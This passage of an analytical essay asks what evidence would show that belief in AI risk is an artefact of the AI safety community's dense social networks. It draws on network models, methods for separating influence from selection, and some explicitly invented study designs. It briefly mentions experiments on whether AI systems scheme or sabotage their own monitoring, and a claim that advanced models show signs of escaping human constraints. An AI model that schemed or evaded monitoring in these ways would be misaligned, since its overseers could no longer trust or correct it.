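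Many members of the public are also worried. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from 2026, in which 55 to 77 percent of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. In a September poll reported in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), about two thirds saw a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. The pollsters asked just after prominent people in the industry had issued warnings. Respondents who had heard and believed the warnings were repeating the insiders' judgement, so their answers add little independent evidence.

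In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the theory journal of the Chinese Communist Party, published an essay on AI governance. It warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves itself faster and faster, could threaten human survival. The essay is unlikely to have been written out of deference to American companies. Two months earlier, TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* had reported that China was dismissing their call for a slowdown as a "Cold War tactic".

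The *Qiushi* essay may not be independent confirmation. Its author probably has no personal ties to anyone in Berkeley, but could have read the argument in a book or article. The British mathematician I. J. Good described an intelligence explosion in 1965, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* made the idea famous, and a Chinese translation of the book has been on sale for years. If the author took the argument from Bostrom, the essay shows that one more reader found it convincing. How much evidence that adds depends on how carefully the author checked the argument, and a party journal may have political reasons for what it prints.

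Concern among people outside the community counts against one part of the network argument. Dense ties among people in San Francisco and London can't explain why someone without those ties holds the same belief, even if they all read the same book. A critic who traces all of this concern to a few writers may be right, but her explanation then relies on the influence of their ideas, as Torres's does, rather than on how densely connected the community is.

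### What there is to explain

The people at the February summit disagreed widely about AI risk, although the network argument treats belief in it as a consensus. They worked in the same field and many had access to the same memos, but their estimates of the chance of disaster ranged from 5 to 95 percent, a 361-fold difference in odds.

The community's best-known figures disagree nearly as much. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe that include more than 95 percent for Yudkowsky, 50 percent for Karnofsky and 46 percent for Christiano, though they may not all mean the same thing by a catastrophe. All three were among the people forum users most often named when asked whose views on timelines they defer to. A follower who wanted to adopt their opinion about the danger would therefore have to choose among them. Among AI researchers more widely,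 the listed estimates range from below 0.01 percent for Yann LeCun to 99.9 percent for Roman Yampolskiy.

In failed runs of Zollman's model, the false consensus is an agreement about what to do. Nobody goes on testing the better theory, though the agents' credences can differ. The people at the summit also agree about what to do, since they think AI risk deserves their working lives, but the comparison still fails because Zollman's short-sighted agents never reason as many of these people do. About half of them put the probability of disaster at 25 percent or less, and they work on it anyway for the same reason that people insure their houses against fires they don't expect.

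Some simulated groups do stay divided, such as Jonard's sparse groups and Zollman's stubborn agents. A critic could model the AI safety community on either, but density isn't what keeps people in error in those groups.

She could reply that the members agree on the claim that matters, because everyone at the summit gave at least 5 percent. But at least half of the researchers who answered the AI Impacts survey, most of whom have no special interest in the subject, also gave at least 5 percent. The insiders differ in how high their estimates are. Moving from 5 to 25 percent multiplies the odds by about six, and part of even that difference comes from the wording of the questions.

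A difference of that size could arise without anyone influencing anyone else, because people who are already worried tend to go where others discuss the same worry. The summit's organisers warned that their figures probably overrepresent people who had already decided that these risks deserve attention.

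## What evidence would a successful network debunking have to supply?

If worried people seek one another out, a close-knit community of believers will form whether or not its ties change anyone's mind. A critic who thinks the ties produced the belief has to rule out this explanation and several others. Methods for doing so come from modellers, who have worked out how to check a simulation against the world, and from statisticians who study how behaviour spreads.

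### From validation to a list of requirements

The economist Leigh Tesfatsion, in *Empirical Validation and Verification of Agent-Based Models*, divides validation into four checks:

- **Input validation:** Do the model's starting conditions match the real ones? In a simulated stock market, for example, are there as many traders as in the real market?
- **Process validation:** Do the agents affect one another in the way that real people do?
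- **Descriptive output validation:** Does the model reproduce the data that its makers used to build it?
- **Predictive output validation:** Does it forecast data that they held back, or that arrived later?

A model that passes one check may fail another. Graebner (2018), in *How to Relate Models to Reality?*, gives the example of Babylonian astronomers, who predicted eclipses very accurately without knowing what made the planets move. A model can also reproduce old data only because it has enough adjustable parameters to fit almost any data.

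To debunk AI risk belief with a network model, a critic would have to do seven things:

1. State which belief the network explains, and which option in the model it corresponds to.
2. Map who influenced whom, with dates.
3. Show that the community's size, evidence and habits fall in the range where dense ties do harm.
4. Separate influence from selection and from shared evidence.
5. Show that a network model fits the history of opinion better than a model in which people simply respond to public evidence.
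6. Show that the belief would have persisted even if it had been false.
7. Deal with the grounds for the belief that outsiders can check for themselves.

The map and the range fall under input validation. Separating influence from selection falls under process validation, and the comparison with history covers both kinds of output validation. The list also includes persistence and checkable grounds because even a fully validated model would not settle whether the believers have good grounds.

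### Which belief, and which option?

A network might explain why its members agree to work on AI risk without explaining their estimates of that risk, which vary widely. Before looking at the data, the critic has to say which she means to explain.

The debunker also has to match belief in AI risk to an option in the model. If she relies on Zollman's simulations, she has to identify a hypothesis that the community dropped, such as the view that ordinary engineering will keep advanced AI under control.

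Two historians could look for such an episode by independently reading the community's papers and forum posts from its first fifteen years. They would list the hypotheses members worked on, who worked on each, and when they stopped. The record would support the critic's model if it showed that members had tested the reassuring hypothesis and given up after a few discouraging results. If they never tested it, or never stopped testing it, she would need a different model.

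### Who influenced whom, and when?

Existing maps of the field, such as the one in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, rely on author lists and publication dates, which don't show what people believed or who persuaded whom.

Quelle, Denker and colleagues (2025), in *Simple contagion drives population-scale platform migration*, had much better data on a different question. They asked whether academics who left Twitter (now X) for its rival Bluesky were following one another. They matched 276,431 academics on Twitter with a census of 16.7 million Bluesky accounts, so they knew who was connected to whom on Twitter and the day each person joined Bluesky. About 18 percent of the academics had joined.

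There is usually no record of when someone adopted a belief, and people remember their own changes of mind badly. But if training programmes have kept their old application forms, a researcher could read what applicants said about AI before they met anyone on the programme. She could combine the forms with dated forum posts and interviews about what people had read and whom they had talked to.

The critic's case would be stronger if most people became worried about AI risk soon after they began working with worried colleagues, and if those colleagues had passed news of results to one another. It would be weaker if most had been worried before they knew anyone in the field. If most people named the same book as the source of their worry, the critic would have evidence of a common source but not of a dense network.

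### Does the community fall in the harmful range?

In the simulations, dense ties do harm only when the evidence is thin, the group is small and its members give up quickly. A critic therefore needs figures showing whether the AI risk community meets these conditions. Šešelja mentions a modeller who used publication records to set the numbers in a simulation of science. That method would work here for the community's size, but less well for how quickly its members give up. Graebner notes that in a simulated market, the traders' starting wealth is easier to check than how they make decisions.

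A researcher could still look for traces of the habits. She could take twenty ideas that have gone out of favour in AI safety and record, for each, how many people worked on it, how many discouraging results appeared before most of them left, and whether anyone carried on. She would also record whether universities or companies outside the community went on producing relevant evidence. These records wouldn't determine one exact setting for the model, so she would have to run it over the whole range of settings consistent with them.

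If dense groups did clearly worse than sparse ones across most of that range, the critic would have met this requirement. If they did worse only in a small part of it, or if the records showed stubborn people who kept testing unpopular ideas, the defender could reasonably say that the model describes some other community. Even a result that holds across the range isn't conclusive, because, as Šešelja warns, it could depend on an assumption nobody has thought to vary.

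### Influence, selection and shared evidence

Parents ask their children whether they would jump off a bridge if a friend did. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, imagine a boy called Ian who answers yes, and list possible reasons. Perhaps his friend Joey's example inspired him. Perhaps they became friends because both love roller coasters, and that taste for thrills makes them both jump. Or perhaps they are both on the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in November 1940 as it collapses, and jumping is safer than staying.

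Friends in the AI safety community could share a belief in AI risk because of influence, selection or shared evidence. An observer who sees only that friends agree can't tell which explanation is correct, yet each has different implications for the belief. For example, friends who all jump off a bridge because it is collapsing are responding to shared evidence, and they are right to jump.

Shalizi and Thomas prove that the order in which friends adopt a belief is not enough to show influence when a hidden trait affects both whom people befriend and what they do. If Joey became worried about AI in 2021 and Joey's friend Ian did in 2022, the hidden trait could be temperament. Joey's belief is a clue to Joey's temperament, which is a clue to Ian's because they are friends. Ian's temperament affects what Ian comes to believe, so Joey's belief predicts Ian's later belief even if they never discuss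 AI.

A made-up example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that half of all people are cautious by temperament, that 60 percent of cautious people and 20 percent of the others believe in AI risk, that 80 percent of friends share a temperament, and that nobody influences anybody. If Joey believes, there is a 75 percent chance that he is cautious, and so a 65 percent chance that his friend Ian is. Ian then has a 46 percent chance of believing. If Joey doesn't believe, Ian's chance is only 36 percent. A naive observer would conclude that having a friend who believes makes people 1.28 times as likely to believe.

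Researchers have to measure the hidden trait, or at least the part of it that shapes either friendships or beliefs. Otherwise they need strong assumptions or a different design. Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help, and neither does controlling for what Ian believed earlier.

Defenders face the same problem in reverse. Shalizi and Thomas also simulated people of two types who tend to befriend their own type. Each person starts with a choice made by coin flip, and in each round one person copies a random friend. Type has no effect on choice. After 3,000 rounds, one choice had still become associated with one type, and in some runs the association later reversed. So if people with technical training believe in AI risk more often than others do, that is not yet evidence that their training helped them see the danger, because they may have copied one another.

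### Designs that help

One way to detect selection is to look at people who could not have influenced each other. A researcher could compare each member of an office with her colleagues and with people the same manager hired after she left. If she resembles the later hires as closely as she resembles her colleagues, selection explains the resemblance. Felix Elwert and Nicholas Christakis used a comparison of this kind in 2008, but *Identification and estimation of causal peer effects using instrumental variables* (2025) points out that they gave no formal method for removing all of the bias. Later statisticians have tried to supply one.

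Another approach is to estimate the hidden traits from the network itself, since people with many friends in common are probably alike. *Estimating Causal Peer Influence in Homophilous Social Networks by Inferring Latent Locations* (Shalizi and McFowland, 2016) proved that this can work if the network grew in one of two standard ways and the effects are additive. *A Bayesian Approach to Estimate Causal Peer Influence* (Um, 2024) extended the method to several networks at once and applied it to secondary-school teachers' beliefs and the colleagues they ask for advice. That is close to what a study of AI safety would need, though nobody knows whether the AI safety network grew in a way that suits the method.

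A critic who can't measure the hidden trait can ask how strong it would have to be to explain the whole observed ratio. In the example with Ian and Joey, selection alone produced a ratio of 1.28. If the observed ratio were 1.9, dividing it by 1.28 would leave a ratio of about 1.5 to attribute to influence, assuming that a believing friend multiplies everyone's chances equally. If it were 1.2, selection would be enough to explain all of it.

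Clark (2026), in *Sensitivity Bounds and Conservative Inference for Contagion under Latent Homophily*, applied this kind of reasoning to the American bank rescue of 2008. The House of Representatives rejected the bill on 29 September and passed an amended version four days later, after 58 members switched from no to yes. Members' votes seemed to follow those of connected colleagues. This finding held if hidden similarity between connected members was mild, but not if it was moderate or strong. These votes were public, so a critic should not expect it to be easier to show influence on private beliefs about AI.

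The best evidence comes from events that change people's contacts for reasons unrelated to their views. Quelle and colleagues studied one such event. On 30 August 2024, Brazil suspended X after a court order, and about 7 percent of the Brazilian academics in the study joined Bluesky within thirty days. The team compared academics in other countries who had followed no Brazilians, a few, or at least four. The ban had not cut any of these people off from X, so a difference between the groups in how often they joined Bluesky would point to the influence of their Brazilian contacts. In a second analysis, they matched each person whose contact had just moved with similar people whose contacts had not.

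A study of people joining Bluesky found that a person's chance of joining roughly doubled within a day of a contact's move and fell back within a week. Naive comparisons had exaggerated this influence about tenfold. The same correction need not apply to beliefs about AI, because Bluesky becomes more useful as one's friends join, while friends' worry doesn't make AI more dangerous. Still, a critic who observes only that believers know one another should expect much of the apparent influence to disappear on closer inspection.

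### A study with invented numbers

The following study would separate influence from selection and from shared evidence. All its results are invented.

An eight-week introductory course on AI safety has 1,200 participants. Before it starts, each privately estimates the chance that AI causes a catastrophe. Half (the worried) say at least 10 percent, and half (the doubters) say less. The organisers randomly assign everyone to discussion groups of six, and all groups read the same material.

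The lottery places about 300 of the 600 doubters with at least three worried people among their five companions, and the rest with fewer. The two sets of doubters otherwise differ only by chance. They also get the same reading, so neither selection nor the reading can explain a difference between them at the end.

| Doubters' companions | Number of doubters | Gave at least 10 percent after the course |
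|---|---|---|
| Mostly worried | 300 | 108 (36 percent) |
| Mostly doubters | 300 | 72 (24 percent) |

The companions made a difference of 12 percentage points. With groups of this size, the true difference is probably between about 5 and 19 points, or a somewhat wider range if we account for group members influencing one another. The organisers have to count everyone they assigned, including dropouts, because doubters may be more likely to leave a worried group.

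Suppose the organisers had also asked about friends outside the course, and found that 70 percent of participants with mostly worried friends were worried themselves, compared with 30 percent of the rest. That gap of 40 points looks like strong influence, but it mixes influence with selection. The lottery isolates the influence. (It doesn't follow that influence accounts for 12 of the 40 points, since friendships last longer than eight weeks.)

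So far, the study shows that companions change minds, but not whether they do so by giving good reasons. To find out, the organisers add forty claims about AI whose answers they know but the participants don't, such as the results of experiments that a laboratory has finished but not yet published. Participants answer alone, hear their group's views and answer again. Suppose that people who disagree with their group's majority switch to its answer 40 percent of the time when that answer is right and 35 percent of the time when it is wrong. A convert's agreement then has a Bayes factor of only 40/35, or 1.14. If the figures were 50 and 10 percent, the factor would be 5, and the discussions would be helping people tell right answers from wrong ones.

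A large difference between the two sets of doubters, together with indiscriminate switching, would therefore support the critic. The defender would be supported by no difference, or by a difference with careful switching. For example, a 12-point difference with careful switching would show that people learn from their companions, which doesn't discredit what they believe.

Neither comparison tests density. To test it, the organisers would let half the groups read one another's notes each week and keep the other half separate. Dense ties would be the cause if the linked groups more often ended up *all* wrong about the same claim. Suppose this happened on six of the forty claims among the linked groups and on one among the separate groups. That would be good evidence that dense ties can do harm among people who discuss AI, though beginners on a short course may behave differently from researchers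 with twenty years in the field.

### Does a network model fit the history better?

People in Zollman's model respond to evidence too, so the critic can't make her case just by showing that the community ignored some evidence. She has to compare two models that differ only in what information reaches people: one in which they learn mainly through their network ties, and one in which everyone sees the same public events, such as the release of a surprisingly capable system, and draws their own conclusions.

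The two models make different predictions. If ties matter most, opinion should change in sequence, with people following their contacts by weeks or months. If public evidence matters most, people with many ties and people with none should change at about the same time. Their worry should also fall after reassuring news, as well as rise after alarming news.

Quelle and colleagues simulated academics who moved to Bluesky because of a single contact, only after several contacts had gone, in response to an outside shock, or spontaneously. They trained a program to recognise each pattern and used it to label the real moves. They found that single contacts were the main cause, shocks produced short surges, and few people needed repeated encouragement. A critic could do the same for opinions about AI if she had data on when people changed their minds.

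Graebner explains that a good fit with the past would not be enough, because usually many mechanisms could have produced the same history. One well-known simulation of the Anasazi, an ancient people of the American Southwest, matches the historical data very well but leaves important questions about them unanswered. The critic should therefore fit both models to opinions up to, say, 2022 and then test which better predicts opinions from 2023 to 2026.

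Šešelja uses a measure of explanatory power that would summarise the result. For a hypothesis h and evidence e, it is

(P(h given e) − P(h given not-e)) / (P(h given e) + P(h given not-e))

The score runs from −1, when the evidence rules the hypothesis out, to 1. If the ring and the complete network start out equally likely, the published counts for ulcer research give the complete network a score of about −0.74. The critic needs a clearly positive score for AI risk. A score near zero would mean that the history of opinion doesn't favour her explanation.

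### Would the belief have survived if it were false?

A belief that people would hold whether or not it was true is a poor guide to the truth. The philosopher Boaz Miller's *When is consensus knowledge based?* gives the example of a joint report on the dangers of atomic radiation that leading American geneticists issued in 1956. The report hid major disagreements about safe doses, because the geneticists feared that physicists would otherwise claim the subject and thought the public could not cope with scientific uncertainty. They would probably have presented a united front whatever the evidence was.

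Nobody can rerun history with harmless AI, but a researcher can watch how believers respond to reassuring results. The rules of probability make this a fair test. Suppose that someone puts the chance of catastrophe at 25 percent. A laboratory is about to test whether a new model sabotages its own monitoring. She thinks there is a 30 percent chance that it will, and says she would then raise her estimate to 40 percent. If it doesn't, she has to come down to about 19 percent, because her possible future estimates must average out at her present one:

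0.3 × 40 + 0.7 × 18.6 = 25

A researcher could ask a few hundred people inside and outside the community to make such commitments before a series of tests, then ask for their estimates again afterwards. If members raised their estimates after alarming results but didn't lower them after reassuring ones, the critic would have strong evidence that the belief is shielded from contrary evidence. If they lowered their estimates roughly as much as they had promised, she would have to give up this part of her case. The commitments matter because someone with a lot of other evidence may be right to change their estimate only a little.

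The researcher could also study old forecasts. Members have made many predictions about AI's capabilities and behavior, and some of these must have been wrong. She would check whether the forecasters admitted their errors and whether they became less confident about related claims. She would need to be careful about what each forecast implied, because someone who expected a dangerous system by 2025 and didn't get one was wrong about the date but not necessarily about the danger.

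### What can outsiders check for themselves?

Kahane's form of the debunking argument works only if nothing that tracks the truth helps to sustain the belief. Even if the critic has met every requirement so far, some believers could still point to grounds that don't depend on trusting anyone, most obviously experiments on existing AI systems. If researchers publish the instructions they gave a system and everything it did in response, an outsider with access to the system can repeat the experiment.

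The meaning of a result is harder to check. Even researchers who take the risk seriously have warned that the field is close-knit and its members read too much into signs of scheming. A study could separate the results from their interpretation. Its organisers would ask engineers with no ties to the field to repeat twenty influential experiments. They would then write two descriptions of each result, one using the original paper's wording, such as "deceived" or "schemed", and the other reporting only what the system did. Accident investigators, security specialists and sceptical academics would each read one version, chosen at random, and say how worried it made them about more capable systems.

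If the experiments failed to repeat, or if most of the worry disappeared when the results were described without the community's vocabulary, the critic could say that even these grounds depend on the community's habits of interpretation. If the experiments held up and the plain descriptions worried outsiders nearly as much, a network explanation would not weaken this part of the case for AI risk. In both cases, the experiments concern only present systems, and the step from there to human extinction rests on arguments that the critic would have to answer one by one.

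### What the defenders would have to show

Defenders who cite the community's agreement as a reason to believe in AI risk also have a burden of proof. Miller argues that people may treat a consensus as a sign of knowledge only when knowledge is the best explanation of it. He gives three conditions and says each is a matter of degree.

*Social calibration* means that the parties share standards of evidence and interpret the claim they agree on in the same way. Miller's example of failure is the 1994 United Nations population conference in Cairo, where delegates endorsed terms such as "family planning" and "women's empowerment" that each could interpret differently. Defenders would have to show that believers mean the same thing by "catastrophe". They could give a few hundred believers the same dozen imaginary futures and ask which ones count as catastrophes.

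*Apparent consilience of evidence* means that different lines of evidence all seem to support the conclusion and that nobody is suppressing evidence against it. For AI risk, the lines might be theoretical arguments about goals, experiments on current systems, and the record of other technologies that escaped their makers' control. Defenders would have to show that these don't all depend on the same assumption.

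This condition is more favorable to close-knit groups than Goldman's test is, because it depends on how varied the evidence is rather than how isolated the people are. Miller points out that teams who divide up the work have to rely on one another's results, and that they often reach better-supported conclusions than people working alone.

*Social diversity* means that the people who agree have different backgrounds and interests. Miller imagines a consensus that passive smoking doesn't cause lung cancer, supported by both population studies and chemistry. Anyone who learned that tobacco companies had paid for all the studies would rightly become suspicious, even though the lines of evidence still agreed. AI safety has a similar problem, since one funder supplied most of the field's money in 2025. Defenders could reply by finding researchers with other sources of income who reached the same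 conclusion from their own work.

Diversity isn't a complete safeguard either, because different people can have different bad reasons for the same view. Miller thinks this happened with stomach ulcers. Palmer had great prestige, physiologists thought the stomach was too acidic for bacteria, and drug companies earned more from long-term antacid treatment than they would have from a single course of antibiotics. Similarly, a safety charity, an AI company and a politician might each have a different reason to talk up the dangers of AI.

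If defenders can't meet these conditions, they can't justifiably cite the agreement as extra evidence, though Miller stresses that the belief may still be true and well supported.

### How much each conclusion needs

A critic doesn't have to meet all seven requirements to establish something worthwhile.

| Conclusion | What the critic has to supply |
|---|---|
| The believers' agreement counts for less than their number suggests | A clear statement of the belief, and a rough map showing that many believers share sources or joined because they already agreed |
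| Dense ties explain the agreement | The belief and its counterpart in the model, the dated map, the harmful range, the separation of influence from selection and shared evidence, and the better fit with history |
| Believers are not justified | The belief, the dated map, the separation of influence, persistence in the face of contrary results, and an answer to the checkable grounds |
| The belief is false | Evidence about AI, which none of the seven requirements provides |

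To support the modest conclusion in the first row, the critic doesn't need to distinguish influence from selection, because selection and unchecked influence both make the members' agreement weaker evidence. Only good evidence that members reached or tested the belief independently would restore the agreement's full weight.

The third row doesn't mention the harmful range or the fit with history. Someone could show that believers defer blindly and ignore contrary results without using Zollman's model. They would need the model only if they claimed that the *density* of the believers' ties was to blame.

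A critic may object that hardly any social explanation could meet this standard. Historians explain the rise of political movements without lotteries or held-out data, and most people accept their explanations. If every account of how a belief spread needed seven separate studies, no one could criticise a community for groupthink until it was too late to matter.

This is partly right. The persistence requirement in particular depends on what would have happened under conditions nobody can observe, and the best available study only approximates an answer. Also, not every use of a model needs every kind of validation. Graebner says it makes no sense to complain that a rough illustration of a mechanism fails to match the data, since nobody built it to do that. A critic who says only that dense ties *might* have misled the community doesn't have to meet most of the requirements on the list.

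But stronger claims need stronger evidence, and researchers have met demanding versions of this standard. Quelle and colleagues separated influence from selection for more than a quarter of a million people. Historians of the tobacco industry had no lottery, but documents recording the companies' methods served much the same purpose. The same standard applies to anyone who says that sceptics dismiss AI risk only because their colleagues do. Shalizi and Thomas end their paper by warning that it is irresponsible either to accept strong causal stories about society without careful checking or to dismiss them out of hand.
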